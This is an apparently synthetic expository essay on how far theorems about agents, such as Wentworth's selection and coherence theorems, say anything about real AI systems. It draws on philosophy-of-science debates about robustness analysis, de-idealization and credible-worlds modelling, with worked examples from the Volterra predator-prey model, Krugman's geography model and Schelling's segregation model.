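# When theorems about agents tell us something about real AI systems

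## What theorems about agents say and when a proof is informative

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that studies agents mathematically. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions towards some end. A person, a bacterium swimming towards sugar, a trading firm and a trained AI system all count. Researchers write down a simplified definition of an agent and prove what follows from it, hoping to learn about AI systems that nobody has built yet or whose inner workings nobody can read. Two typical results are that an agent nobody can exploit behaves as if it maximized expected utility (utility being a number for how good an outcome is), and that an agent competent at many goals contains a model of its world. People accept the proofs but dispute whether such a theorem gives any reason to believe something about a target system, meaning the real thing that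 someone wants to learn about, such as a particular language-model agent.

### Selection theorems

*Selection Theorems* (2021), by the independent researcher John Wentworth, gave much of this work a common framework. A selection theorem is a result about what kind of agent a process will favour across a broad class of environments. The process could be natural selection, the training of a machine-learning model, or a market that bankrupts unprofitable firms. A trait is "selected for" when the process tends to produce or keep agents that have it because it helps them on whatever the process rewards. The theorem need not describe the process. It is enough to prove that every strategy without the trait does strictly worse than some other strategy, since we then expect the better strategy to win if the process can find it.

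*Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), an introduction written for a contest at Berkeley, gives the example of two prototype mopping robots. One polishes the floor, then rates the room as cleaner without polish, strips the polish off, and repeats the cycle forever. The other polishes the floor and moves to the next room. A builder who keeps the robots that finish the job will end up with robots that rank the states of a room consistently, even if the builder never thought about rankings.

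Wentworth calls what such a theorem describes the agent's "type signature". In programming, a function's type signature gives the kinds of input and output it has, but not how the function gets from one to the other. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" have the same type signature because both take a number and return a number. For an agent, Wentworth asks which mathematical objects represent its parts, what passes between those parts and the environment, and how this abstract description relates to the underlying physical system.

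Coherence theorems, which connect avoiding sure losses with expected utility, are the leading example. They describe an agent using a utility function and a probability distribution, and the agent interacts with its environment only through bets whose outcomes the theorist has specified in advance. The link to the physical system is purely behavioural, in that the agent acts as though it had a utility function, whatever goes on inside it. Some of this description is proved and some, such as the bets, is assumed. Wentworth observes that theorems about agents usually mix the two, and that the assumptions often go unstated. *Understanding Selection Theorems* lists what a simple coherence theorem assumes: a measurable, interchangeable resource, a set of world states, actions in the form of bets, and a component that chooses among them. It warns that many people invoke the theorem without checking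 these assumptions.

### Policies, reward functions and regret

Many theorems about agents use terms such as policy, reward function and regret, which a small example can explain. A machine's world has two states, a Left room and a Right room, and the machine has two actions, stay and switch. A policy is a rule that gives the machine's action in every situation. If the action depends only on the current room, there are four possible policies. A reward function assigns a number to each state, say 1 to Right and 0 to Left, and after each move the machine collects the number for the room it is in. Regret is how much less a policy collects than the best possible policy would have. The table gives the results for a machine that starts in Left and makes three moves.

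| Policy | Rooms entered | Reward if Right pays | Regret if Right pays | Reward if Left pays | Regret if Left pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch in Left, stay in Right | R, R, R | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Always switch | R, L, R | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always stay | L, L, L | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Stay in Left, switch in Right | L, L, L | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Regret depends on both the policy and the reward function, so a policy with no regret under one reward function can have the most possible under another. The two policies that never leave Left have the same regret under every reward function, because they differ only in what the machine would do in Right, which it never reaches.

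### From a theorem to a claim about a system

Every theorem about agents has the form "if a system satisfies A, then it has property B." To conclude that a particular system has B, we also need to show that it satisfies A, which takes empirical evidence rather than a proof.

DragonGod, who reviewed Wentworth's post, compares selection theorems with a result about sorting. A program that sorts n items by comparing two at a time must distinguish n! possible orderings. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orderings, and in the worst case the program needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons. For ten items, that is 22. This bound holds for any hardware and any code, as long as the program sorts by comparisons. Radix sort doesn't meet that assumption, because it sorts numbers digit by digit without comparing them to each other, so it isn't a counterexample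 to the theorem. DragonGod worries that being an agent may be a similar assumption, and that important AI systems will not meet it. Base language models, which are trained only to predict text, do not fit the usual picture of an agent well.

In AXRP's 2022 podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth describes how financial markets violate an assumption of the coherence theorems. An efficient market offers nobody a sure profit, so according to the theorems it ought to have a utility function. Economists had already shown that it need not have one. The rate at which the market will exchange Apple shares for Google shares can depend on how the traders reached their present holdings, because that history affects which of them are rich. The theorems assume there is no such path dependence, and this assumption is usually left unstated. Wentworth argued that the theorems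 needed revising.

Few real systems satisfy a theorem's assumptions exactly, so most applications rest on the looser claim that its conclusions may be approximately true because its assumptions are "sufficiently close to the truth". Gibbard and Varian (1978) put it this way for economics in *Economic Models*, in a passage quoted in the University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling*. How close is sufficient depends on the theorem. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a deduction is useless to a physicist without a further proof that the conclusion stays nearly true when the premise is only nearly true (quoted at length in Guillaume (2011), *On the Philosophical Import of Some Accomplishments of Newton da Costa*). His example is a particle moving on a surface shaped like a bull's forehead, with horns and ears that stretch to infinity. From some exact starting positions and directions,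 the particle circles the right horn forever. But for any horn or ear, there are other starts arbitrarily close to these from which the particle runs off to infinity along it. Measuring the start more precisely can guarantee a few more turns around the right horn, but it cannot rule out that the particle eventually leaves.

### Whether every proof restates its premises

Anyone who accepts a theorem's assumptions has in a sense already accepted its conclusion. A critic could therefore dismiss any theorem about agents by saying that the theorist assumed the conclusion. This is an old complaint, and it applies to all of mathematics.

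In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill argued that a syllogism assumes what it is meant to prove. For example, all men are mortal, and the Duke of Wellington, then still alive, is a man, so the Duke is mortal. But nobody can be sure that all men are mortal while doubting that the Duke is. Mill thought this objection unanswerable. He thought it no help to reply that the premises contain the conclusion only implicitly, since that does not explain how geometry can be "wrapt up" in a few definitions and axioms. His solution was that the real inference happens earlier, when people infer from the deaths of John, Thomas and others that men in general die. They record this result in a general sentence, and applying it to the Duke is then a matter of reading that record.

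Edward Buckner, in a 2007 commentary for the Logic Museum, a website on the history of logic, calls Mill's argument astonishingly bad. He points out that an examiner who has marked anonymous papers can be certain that every candidate passed and still not know that Susan passed, because the examiner doesn't know she was a candidate. Likewise, applying a theorem about agents to a particular system requires the premise that the theorem covers that system, which is the premise people are most likely to skip.

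A theorem can look uninformative even before anyone applies it. *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) explains why, using a standard theory that measures the information in a statement P as 1 − Pr(P), so that a statement is more informative the more possibilities it rules out. A logical truth has probability 1 and therefore carries no information. Since Q follows from some premises exactly when "if the premises, then Q" is a logical truth, no valid deduction adds information by this measure. The philosopher Carl Hempel accepted this and held that a theorem can be new only psychologically. The logician Jaakko Hintikka called it a scandal, asking what the point of mathematics would be if deduction gave no new information.

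Hintikka answered by distinguishing two quantities. Depth information is everything the premises rule out. Deduction never increases it, and no general method exists for computing it. Surface information is what a reasoner can compute, and deduction does increase it. D'Agostino and Floridi object that this still counts all reasoning with "and", "or" and "not" as uninformative, even though, if a widely held conjecture is true, no efficient procedure can work out in general what follows from such premises. They propose grading an inference by how far the reasoner must make temporary suppositions that go beyond the premises. Both sides agree that premises can rule something out without anyone being able to see it, and that a proof lets people see it. For example, the sorting bound was true of every comparison-based program before anyone had counted the orderings.

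### When a theorem does restate its premises

Some arguments really are circular, but it is hard to define circularity without making every valid proof circular. Sgaravatti (2013), in *Petitio Principii* (the Latin name for begging the question), works through several definitions. Requiring the conclusion to appear among the premises is too narrow, because it excludes "p or q; p or not-q; therefore p". Requiring that the premises could not be true unless the conclusion were true is too broad, because every valid argument meets that condition. Sgaravatti instead defines an argument as circular, relative to a body of evidence, if a person with that evidence must have a justified belief in the conclusion in order to have a justified belief in the premises. Long proofs are not circular under this definition, since a person can be justified in believing the axioms of arithmetic without having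 any justified belief about Fermat's Last Theorem.

The definition is relative to evidence, so the same argument can be circular for one person and good practice for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) gives two cases involving Jessica and Jocelyn, who are indistinguishable twins. In the first, someone sees a girl who looks like Jessica, concludes that she is Jessica, and infers that she is not Jocelyn. The observer learns nothing new from this inference, because the girl's looks support the claim that she is Jessica only if the observer has separate reason to rule out Jocelyn. In the second, the girl's passport identifies her as Jessica, and the same inference does give the observer something new.

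By this test, a theorem about agents restates its premises and is uninformative about a target when we could not have reason to believe the target meets the premises without already having reason, independent of the proof, to believe the conclusion.

The two-room machine can supply a theorem that passes. Suppose an engineer can't see the machine run but knows from its circuit diagram that it stores one action per room and has no other memory. A counter shows that it collected a reward of 2 in three moves, starting in Left, with the reward in Right. Only one of the four policies collects 2, so the engineer can conclude that the machine leaves the rewarding room, Right, every time it gets there. The engineer needs both the diagram and the counter to work this out.

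The theorem is also much more sensitive to errors in some of its premises than in others. Suppose the machine takes the wrong action once in a thousand moves, at random, and the engineer thought the four policies equally likely beforehand. A score of 2 still makes it about 99.6 per cent probable that the stored policy is to leave Right. But if the machine has some memory, it can score 2 without ever leaving Right, by waiting one move, switching, and then staying put for good.

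Suppose we define "the machine prefers Right" to mean that it ends every move in Right whenever it can. We can then validly prove that a machine that prefers Right never leaves Right. The word "prefers" makes this theorem sound like psychology, but it fails the test because staying in Right is part of the definition. Any evidence of the preference, whether from the wiring or from watching the machine, has to include evidence that it stays. If "prefers" instead meant an internal state that an engineer could detect separately, the inference from preference to behaviour could tell us something new, but someone would have to establish it because it would no longer follow from the definition.

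An informative theorem can still be inapplicable. The coherence theorems would have told Wentworth something about financial markets if markets had met their conditions.

### What can happen, what tends to happen and what must

People use theorems about agents to support claims of different strengths. The weakest is that something is possible, which a single example can prove. The policy of always switching shows that a machine can score fairly well while repeatedly leaving the room that gives reward. This example doesn't show how often the two occur together.

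A claim that something tends to happen needs a way of weighting the cases. If each of the four policies counts equally, half of them leave Right whenever the machine is there. But a builder who tests all four from Left, with reward given in Right, and keeps the top scorer will never keep either of those two. So a theorem about "most" policies or "most" reward functions bears on a real system only if the process that produced the system weights the possibilities roughly as the theorist did. Wentworth allows selection theorems about what tends to happen, and suggests starting from the biological observation that organisms which stay in one place do not usually develop brains, a generalization that a single exception would not refute.

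It would refute a claim about what must happen. The sorting bound is such a claim, because its proof covers every comparison-based program. A proof that every optimal policy has some trait covers only optimal policies, and training seldom produces an exactly optimal system. For a trained system, the proof supports a tendency at best, and only if near-optimal policies usually share the trait. Near-optimal policies may lack the trait, though. In the two-room world, when Right is the rewarded room, the optimal policy never leaves Right once it arrives, but the second-best policy, which scores one point less, leaves on every visit.

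## Robustness analysis, de-idealization and which false assumptions matter

The engineer who inferred the two-room machine's policy from its score could ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrong move, but not a small amount of memory. Both errors were easy to check because the example was small. Most models contain many idealizations, which are assumptions the modeller makes despite knowing they are false of the target system. It is often hard to tell which of them the result depends on. Scientists have two main ways to find out. In robustness analysis, they derive the result again from different assumptions, which may be just as false as the old ones. In de-idealization, they replace a false assumption with a truer one and see how the result changes.

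### The Volterra principle

The biologist Richard Levins proposed robustness analysis in a 1966 paper on models of animal populations. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) write in *Robustness analysis* that this paper arguably started the current debate. Levins worried that a model's result might come from its simplifications rather than its biology. His remedy was to treat the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", by which he meant the results on which the models roughly agree despite their different simplifications.

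The philosophers' favourite example is the Volterra principle. The mathematician Vito Volterra wanted to explain why predatory fish had become more common in the Adriatic Sea during the First World War, when there was less fishing. The model that he and Alfred Lotka developed has two equations:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here V is the number of prey and P the number of predators. Without predators, the prey multiply at rate r. Predators catch prey at rate a for each predator-prey pair, turn a fraction b of the catch into new predators, and die at rate m.

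Suppose r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.1 and b = 0.5. The prey hold steady when rV = aVP, which requires r/a = 10 predators. The predators hold steady when baVP = mP, which requires m/(ab) = 10 prey. So the balance point for predators depends on how fast the prey grow, and the one for prey depends on how fast the predators die. Add a poison that kills both species at a rate of 0.2, lowering r to 0.8 and raising m to 0.7. The balance point moves to 8 predators and 14 prey, so there are more prey than before even though the poison kills them too. Fishing acts like the poison, so less fishing should mean more predators and fewer prey, as in the Adriatic.

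Populations that start away from the balance point circle around it forever, but the result still holds for their averages. Over a full cycle the prey return to their starting number, so the average of their growth rate, r − aP, must be zero, and the average number of predators must be r/a. The same reasoning gives the average number of prey.

No real sea fits this model, in which prey never run short of food or find anywhere to hide, and predators never get full. The table shows how the balance point moves under other assumptions. The poison kills both species at a rate of 0.2 in every row except the last.

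| Model | Prey, before and after poison | Predators, before and after poison |
|---|---|---|
| Original equations | 10 → 14 | 10 → 8 |
| Food for at most 50 prey | 10 → 14 | 8 → 5.2 |
| Food for at most 50 prey, and each catch takes a predator 0.2 units of time to eat | 12.5 → 19.4 | 9.4 → 5.7 |
| Two prey are always safely hidden | 12 → 16 | 12 → 9.1 |
| Predators interfere with each other slightly (extra deaths of 0.02P²) | 14 → 17.2 | 10 → 8 |
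| Predators interfere with each other strongly (extra deaths of 0.15P²) | 40 → 38 | 10 → 8 |
| Original equations, but the poison kills only prey | 10 → 10 | 10 → 8 |

Limited food, slow eating and hiding places change the numbers but not the result. But if interference between predators, such as fighting, adds deaths at a rate of cP², the poison increases the prey only when c is smaller than the capture rate a. When c is larger, the poison reduces fighting so much that the surviving predators need fewer prey to sustain them, and the number of prey falls. The number of prey per predator still rises (from 4 to 4.75). Some authors state the Volterra principle in terms of relative numbers and others in terms of absolute numbers, and only the relative version holds under strong interference. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, accordingly describes the principle as only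 "somewhat robust" to changes in how predator numbers affect predator growth.

In *The Robust Volterra Principle* (2008), Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman distinguished three kinds of robustness and argued that the principle has all three. A result has parameter robustness if it survives changes to the model's numerical values, structural robustness if it survives changes to what the model includes, such as a limit on food, and representational robustness if it survives a move to another kind of mathematics. To test representational robustness, they replaced the equations with computer simulations that track individual animals. The simulations agreed with the equations, but this agreement was partly engineered. Houkes and colleagues recount that a simulation that did not show the Volterra result was replaced by a more sophisticated one that did. When modellers choose a simulation because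 it shows a result, its agreement is weak evidence for that result.

### Independent routes and robust theorems

The philosopher William Wimsatt extended Levins's idea in 1981 to measurement and experiment. He reasoned that every method has its own errors, so if several methods with unrelated errors give the same answer, the errors are unlikely to explain the agreement. The standard example is Avogadro's constant, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of substance. Physicists got about the same value by many different methods, which persuaded people that molecules are real.

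Wimsatt also warned of "illusory robustness", where the methods share an unnoticed error. In evolutionary biology, many different models implied that natural selection acting on whole groups has no real effect, which made the conclusion look secure. Wimsatt traced this agreement to a simplification that all the models shared.

In 2006 Weisberg turned robustness analysis into a four-step procedure, which Houkes and Vaesen describe in *Robust!*. The modeller finds a result that a group of models share, works out which common structure produces it, interprets that structure as a cause in the real world, and looks for conditions under which the structure would not produce the result. This yields a "robust theorem" of the form "other things being equal, if this structure is present, this result will follow". In the Volterra case, the common structure is that more predators slow the growth of the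 prey population, while more prey speed up the growth of the predator population. According to the theorem, in any such pair of species, a poison that kills both will increase the prey and reduce the predators.

The interference model shows why Weisberg's procedure includes a search for conditions that break the connection. Its two species still affect each other in the required way, but when interference is strong, the poison reduces the prey. The phrase "other things being equal" therefore has to exclude strong interference. Someone who had tested only food limits, eating times and hiding places would have seen the connection hold several times and had no reason to suspect this exception.

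### Three kinds of assumption

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) gave the most influential defence of the method in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*. They argue that what it means to change an assumption depends on which of three roles the assumption plays in the model.

- **Substantial assumptions** describe the mechanism that the modeller wants to learn about. The modeller hopes they are true. In the Volterra case, this is the way predators and prey affect each other's growth.
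- **Galilean assumptions** remove other influences so that the mechanism can be studied alone. They are false, but they have a clear meaning, and it is clear what a truer assumption would say. An example is that nothing except predators limits the number of prey.
- **Tractability assumptions** are there only so that the mathematics can be done. An example is that the catch rises in exact proportion to the number of prey. The modeller hopes that their falsehood makes no difference.

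A single term in a model can serve more than one of these purposes. The term aVP expresses the substantial assumption that predators eat prey, but it also gives the relationship an exact mathematical form that nobody believes. Modellers may also learn only later which purpose an assumption was serving.

Their main example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry concentrates in some regions. The model has two initially identical regions, and factory workers can move between them but farm workers cannot. Factories gain from producing on a large scale and from being near many customers, and workers gain from living where many goods are made, so factories and workers attract each other. Competition between factories and the need to serve farm workers in both regions encourage factories to spread out. Krugman found that industry gathers in one region when economies of scale are large, firms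 have strong market power and transport is cheap.

To get this result, Krugman made some convenient assumptions. One was that a fixed fraction of every shipment is lost on the way, like a melting iceberg, so he didn't have to model a transport industry. Later economists built a version with linear transport costs and a different kind of consumer preference, and reached the same main conclusions. The two versions are unrealistic in different ways, and neither is clearly more realistic. Kuorikoski and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that the result comes from what the versions have in common, such as the assumption that transport costs something.

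Changing a Galilean assumption has a different purpose. Krugman assumed that farm goods cost nothing to ship. When other economists dropped this assumption, they found that expensive farm transport can keep industry spread out. Kuorikoski and colleagues think this finding reveals another force that acts on real industry, and so does not count against Krugman's model. The model has a problem only if its result fails when a tractability assumption is changed, since that suggests the result was a by-product of the mathematics.

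### How confidence can rise without new data

Kuorikoski and colleagues argue that a second derivation can change what modellers should believe about the world, even though it provides no new observations, because modellers trust some of their assumptions more than others. If they trust the substantial assumptions but distrust the tractability assumptions, learning that the result doesn't depend on the tractability assumptions should make them more confident in it.

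For example, suppose a modeller thinks a result is equally likely to come from the model's substantial assumptions or from one convenient equation. If it comes from the substantial assumptions, it will still hold when the equation is changed. If it comes from the equation, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a different equation would also produce it. When the modeller tries a second equation and the result still holds, the probability that it comes from the substantial assumptions rises from 50 per cent to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 77 per cent. If the result also holds with a third, unrelated equation, the probability rises to about 92 per cent. But if the third equation distorts the model in the same way as the second, the result was certain to hold again, so the probability stays at 77 per cent.

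The calculation also shows that robustness analysis never raises the probability that the substantial assumptions are true of the target. If the modeller is only 60 per cent sure of that, then the probability that this mechanism is present and produces the result is 60 per cent of 92 per cent, or about 55 per cent. Further derivations could bring it close to 60 per cent but no higher. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept this limit, and say that robustness has no value if the substantial assumptions have no empirical support.

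Hempel's puzzle about deduction is also an objection to any calculation of this kind. McLoone, Orzack and Sober argued in 2025 that accounts of robustness cannot explain how proving a logical truth would change the probability of anything else. Lehtinen replies with rules for reasoners who do not know all the consequences of their beliefs. Under these rules, a new derivation that uses an assumption raises the probability that the result needs that assumption, and a derivation without the assumption lowers it. Lehtinen calls the resulting gain "non-empirical confirmation" and holds that evidence about the world must come from data that support the same models' assumptions or other results.

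### Whether the models are independent

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober had made a more basic criticism in 1993. If we know that one of several models is true and all of them imply a result, then the result is true. But usually we know that every model is false, or don't know whether any is true. Agreement among the models might then reflect only "something common among the frameworks". Robert Sugden similarly doubts that we can learn about the world by comparing models with one another.

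Houkes and colleagues illustrate the point with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households on a checkerboard move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. The board ends up segregated even if each household wants only a third of its neighbours to be like itself. Suppose some result holds in the model however far the households can see. We can infer that it holds in an actual city only if we have reason to believe that the model describes that city correctly for some range of vision, and varying the range doesn't give us that reason.

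Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that Orzack and Sober treat a model as true or false as a whole, when a false model can have true parts. Robustness analysis helps to find out whether the model's result depends on its true parts rather than its false ones. Kuorikoski and colleagues also define independence as a relation between tractability assumptions rather than between whole models. Two such assumptions are independent if the modeller has no reason to think that when one leads to a certain kind of error, the other will too.

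Harris (2021) argues in *The epistemic value of independent lies* that this defence is still appealing because of a misleading analogy with measurement. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the person standing on them probably weighs 300 pounds, and that weight explains why the scales agree, because it causes each reading. But the actual number of fish in the sea doesn't cause a set of equations to imply anything, so if several models with different false assumptions imply the same conclusion, the truth of that conclusion doesn't explain why they agree.

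Harris also rejects the independence condition. Kuorikoski and colleagues require that, given that the result is true, success in deriving it with one tractability assumption should not affect our expectation of success with another. But both derivations use the same substantial assumptions, so success with one should make us expect success with the other. Lehtinen thinks this criticism is sound, but notes that it depends on treating a successful derivation as evidence of what the substantial assumptions can do. The invented numbers above avoid Harris's problem because the successes are independent given where in the models the result comes from, rather than given that the result is true. They support a conclusion about the link between the assumptions and the result, and applying that conclusion to the world requires other evidence. Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, disagrees with this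 whole line of criticism and argues that agreement between models can confirm a hypothesis in the same way as agreement between experiments.

### Assumptions that nobody varies

Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued in 2011 that robustness analysis is a way of discovering hypotheses rather than confirming them. Modellers never replace all their false assumptions, so the result could always depend on one that remains. The replacements also aren't independent of each other, since modellers take them from the same standard set and choose them because they give the desired result.

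One of their examples comes from auction theory. According to the revenue equivalence theorem, different kinds of auction bring the seller the same revenue on average under certain conditions. The theorem holds under many variations, but it fails if one bidder's valuation gives information about another's, as it often does in real auctions. Another example is Henry Horn's model of how the mix of trees in a forest changes over time. Horn checked what happened without the false assumption that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one, but left other false assumptions untested.

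Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, replied that they had never claimed robustness could replace data. They say the auction example supports them, because economists learned that the theorem depends on a false assumption by varying its assumptions. They agree that Horn's single test was not enough, and say confidence should grow gradually as more assumptions are tested. Requiring modellers to replace every false assumption with a true one would mean requiring a perfect copy of reality. By that standard, a model that used 6.65 instead of 6.67 for the leading digits of the gravitational constant would not represent gravity.

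Kuorikoski and colleagues answered the concern about the toolbox by saying that a whole research community carries out robustness analysis. Modellers may want their own results to look robust, but their rivals gain by showing that they are fragile. This answer is reasonable where rivals use different tools, but weaker where the whole field uses the same framework. Kuorikoski and colleagues concede that they share this concern "at least to some extent". If a field never questions its core assumptions, they say, no amount of robustness analysis will confirm a causal mechanism.

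Changing the framework sometimes did change the result. Kevin Zollman found in simulations that a scientific community can sometimes do better when its members share less information, because they don't all settle on the same theory too early. Several models of other kinds gave similar results. But Houkes and colleagues report that AnneMarie Borg and colleagues could not reproduce the finding when they modeled scientists as exchanging arguments. The failure pointed to assumptions about how scientists learn that the earlier models had not included, and so helped show which communities Zollman's result applies to.

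Houkes and Vaesen explain why more variation within a framework would not have revealed this. Suppose we study weights joined by springs on a frictionless surface, and find that they behave the same way however stiff the springs are. We have learned that stiffness doesn't matter on a frictionless surface, but we have no new reason to believe that friction doesn't matter, since every model left it out.

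### Assumptions that cannot be changed alone

Robustness analysis works best when a modeller can replace one assumption and keep everything else fixed. Lisciandra (2017), in *Robustness Analysis and Tractability in Modeling*, points out that this is often impossible for tractability assumptions, because modellers chose them to fit the rest of the mathematics. In Krugman's model, iceberg transport makes the cost of shipping a constant fraction of a product's price. This preserves another convenient feature, that a 1 per cent rise in price always reduces demand by the same percentage. If transport costs take a different form, the equations for demand may no longer work.

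The later version of Krugman's model differs from the original in both transport costs and consumer preferences. Because the main conclusions survived, we know that they don't require Krugman's particular combination of assumptions about the two. If they had disappeared, the comparison would not have shown which change was responsible. It is even harder to trace a result to one assumption when the whole framework changes. When Weisberg and Reisman replaced the Volterra equations with a simulation of individual animals, they also had to add a new factor for the effects of crowding. Lisciandra concludes that such a comparison tests whole models and cannot isolate the effect of one assumption, such as treating the population as a continuous quantity.

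*Model robustness in economics* (2022), a reply to Lisciandra, argues that modellers who replace an assumption need not preserve its mathematical properties, as long as they still represent the same component, such as the cost of transport. This seems right for showing that a result can hold without the assumption of iceberg transport costs, but it doesn't show how to find out why a result disappears when an assumption is replaced.

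### De-idealization and the pendulum

Sometimes we know what an idealization leaves out and can put it back. Ernan McMullin described this process in *Galilean Idealization* (1985), named after Galileo's practice of ignoring complications such as air resistance and allowing for them later. McMullin applied the term to any deliberate simplification of this kind, including simplified descriptions of the object itself, so his term is broader than the Galilean assumptions of Kuorikoski and colleagues. He argued that if a model is roughly right, adding back what it left out should improve its predictions, and the theory behind the model should provide a way to do this. When this happens, it is evidence that the model describes something real.

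A pendulum is a simple example. Textbooks give the time for one full swing as T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length of the pendulum and g the acceleration due to gravity. The force that pulls the weight back towards the middle is proportional to the sine of the angle θ, but the derivation replaces sin θ with θ itself, measured in radians, because the equation is then easy to solve. At 30 degrees, θ is 0.524 and sin θ is 0.5, so the formula overstates the force at the end of the swing by about 5 per cent. The pendulum therefore takes longer than the formula predicts. For a pendulum that swings out to an angle θ on each side, the true time is

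T × (1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + …)

The correction is 0.2 per cent at 10 degrees, about 1.7 per cent at 30 degrees and 18 per cent at 90 degrees. At 30 degrees, nearly all of it comes from the term θ²/16, and a clock designed with the simple formula would lose about 25 minutes a day. Duhem asked for this kind of result, which shows how far the conclusion is from the truth when the premise is only nearly true.

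Robustness analysis would be pointless here, because we already know that sin θ is the right expression and would learn nothing useful by replacing it with some other false one and comparing the answers. Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?*, discusses a similar point that the philosopher James Woodward makes about gravity. If we change the value of the gravitational constant, Newton's theory no longer predicts the planets' movements correctly. This lack of robustness doesn't count against the theory, because the constant has one stable value and we know roughly what it is.

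### Why idealizations are hard to reverse

Few idealizations are as easy to undo as the one in the pendulum formula. Levins thought a population model without simplifications might need 100 simultaneous partial differential equations. Nobody could solve them, the results would mean nothing to us, and some of the quantities would have no known value or even no clear definition. Even when the more accurate assumption is obvious, the mathematics needed to use it may not exist yet. Newton treated each planet as the only one orbiting the sun. He knew that the planets also attract each other, but mathematicians only worked out how to account for this after his death.

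Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan gave a general argument for this in *Deidealization: No Easy Reversals* (2019). They argue that modellers usually have no full description to start from, and that the parts of a model depend on each other too closely to be replaced one at a time. De-idealizing is therefore a creative task, rather than a matter of putting back details that were removed, as philosophers had often assumed. They distinguish four forms of it: recomposing a model out of different parts, reformulating its mathematics, making its abstract concepts concrete, and situating it in a particular time and place.

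The Volterra model shows how these tasks differ. Adding a food limit, which recomposes the model, was easy. Fitting the model to the Adriatic in 1916 would require information that was never in the equations. We would have to make the concept of "the predators" concrete by deciding which species it covers, and situate the model by measuring how much each of them ate and how many the fishing boats caught.

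Reformulating the model can change what its result means. The equations treat births and deaths as continuous, but many animals breed once a year. A natural yearly version multiplies the prey each year by e^(r − aP) and the predators by e^(baV − m). The balance point is the same as before, and the poison still moves it from 10 prey and 10 predators to 14 and 8. But if the populations start slightly away from it, they no longer circle it steadily. Their swings grow over time, so they never return to where they started, and the argument about averages fails. With this more realistic assumption about time, we can still calculate the balance point, but we lose the reason for thinking it describes the long-run numbers. A modeller would have to add something such as a limit on food to get a stable population back.

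Fuller explains how evidence from de-idealization differs from evidence from robustness analysis. After a successful de-idealization, the truer model supports the result, and we no longer need the old one except for convenience. In robustness analysis we need the whole set of models, because the evidence is that the result holds under several different false assumptions. Robustness analysis is therefore most useful when we have several alternative models and none is clearly better.

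Kuorikoski and colleagues recommend robustness analysis mainly for tractability assumptions, since it is often unclear what a truer replacement for one would be. But Fuller points out that some tractability assumptions do have an obvious truer replacement. For example, animals come in whole numbers, and the sun has more than one planet. In such cases the modeller should try to de-idealize. If the result changes, the modeller has corrected it, not shown that it was an accident of the mathematics. The same applies to a theorem about optimal policies, since near-optimality is usually the truer assumption for a trained system.

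## Credible worlds and assumptions that carry the conclusion

Robustness analysis compares false models with each other, so inferring something about the world from them needs a further justification. The economist Robert Sugden asks what could justify that inference in *Credible Worlds* (2000). Sugden builds economic models himself, and admits he sometimes worries that this is only a game, like chess, which began as a model of war and no longer refers to anything outside itself.

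### Schelling's checkerboard as a parallel world

Sugden's favourite example is Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, which anyone can run with coins. You scatter dimes and pennies over a board of 64 squares, leaving some empty. A coin counts as content if at least a third of its neighbours, including diagonal ones, are of its own kind. You then move each discontented coin to the nearest empty square where it would be content, and continue until every coin is content.

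Suppose a coin has eight neighbours and three are of its own kind. If one of those three moves away, the coin has two out of seven, which is less than a third, so it has to move too. Its arrival elsewhere may leave some of its new neighbours with too few of their own kind, so they have to move as well. One move can set off many others, and by the time they stop, the dimes and pennies usually occupy separate areas. Sugden repeated the exercise on a computer and got the same result. The rule does not require segregation, since no coin has to move if dimes and pennies alternate like the colours of a chessboard. But a random scattering almost never settles into that pattern.

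Black and white people often live in separate areas of American cities. Schelling suggested that such sharp segregation can come from a mild wish not to be heavily outnumbered. Sugden points out that the model alone shows only that if people lived on a checkerboard, came in two colours, moved by Schelling's rule and so on, their city would be segregated. He writes, "That is not an empirical claim at all: it is a theorem." To draw a conclusion about Chicago from this theorem, we need induction, which for Sugden means any reasoning from particular cases to more general ones.

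People often make such inferences between real cities. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect it in Cleveland, on the assumption that similar forces are at work there. Sugden proposes treating the checkerboard as one more city, and asks whether Cleveland's geography is any more like Baltimore's than like a checkerboard's. On this view, a model is a constructed parallel world rather than a real city with the details removed, since nobody could say what to remove from Norwich to leave a checkerboard. The model describes a credible world if we can believe that its world could have been real, given what we know about causes. The more easily we can believe this, the more confident we can be in the inference.

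### What credibility requires

Sugden compares credible models to realistic novels. Readers accept invented events in a novel but object when someone acts out of character. Likewise, a model's assumptions should fit together naturally as well as being logically consistent. If an economist assumes that people are brilliant calculators in one part of a model and follow crude rules of thumb in another, we may suspect that the economist chose those assumptions to get a particular answer.

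The assumptions must also agree with what we know about real causes. Psychological and sociological evidence suggests that many people have mild preferences about their neighbours, as Schelling assumed. A modeller can invent other details if they are representative. Similarly, a novelist who needs a middle-aged Englishman can make him a 48-year-old named Frank who lives in Ipswich, but can't give him a name that no such man would plausibly have.

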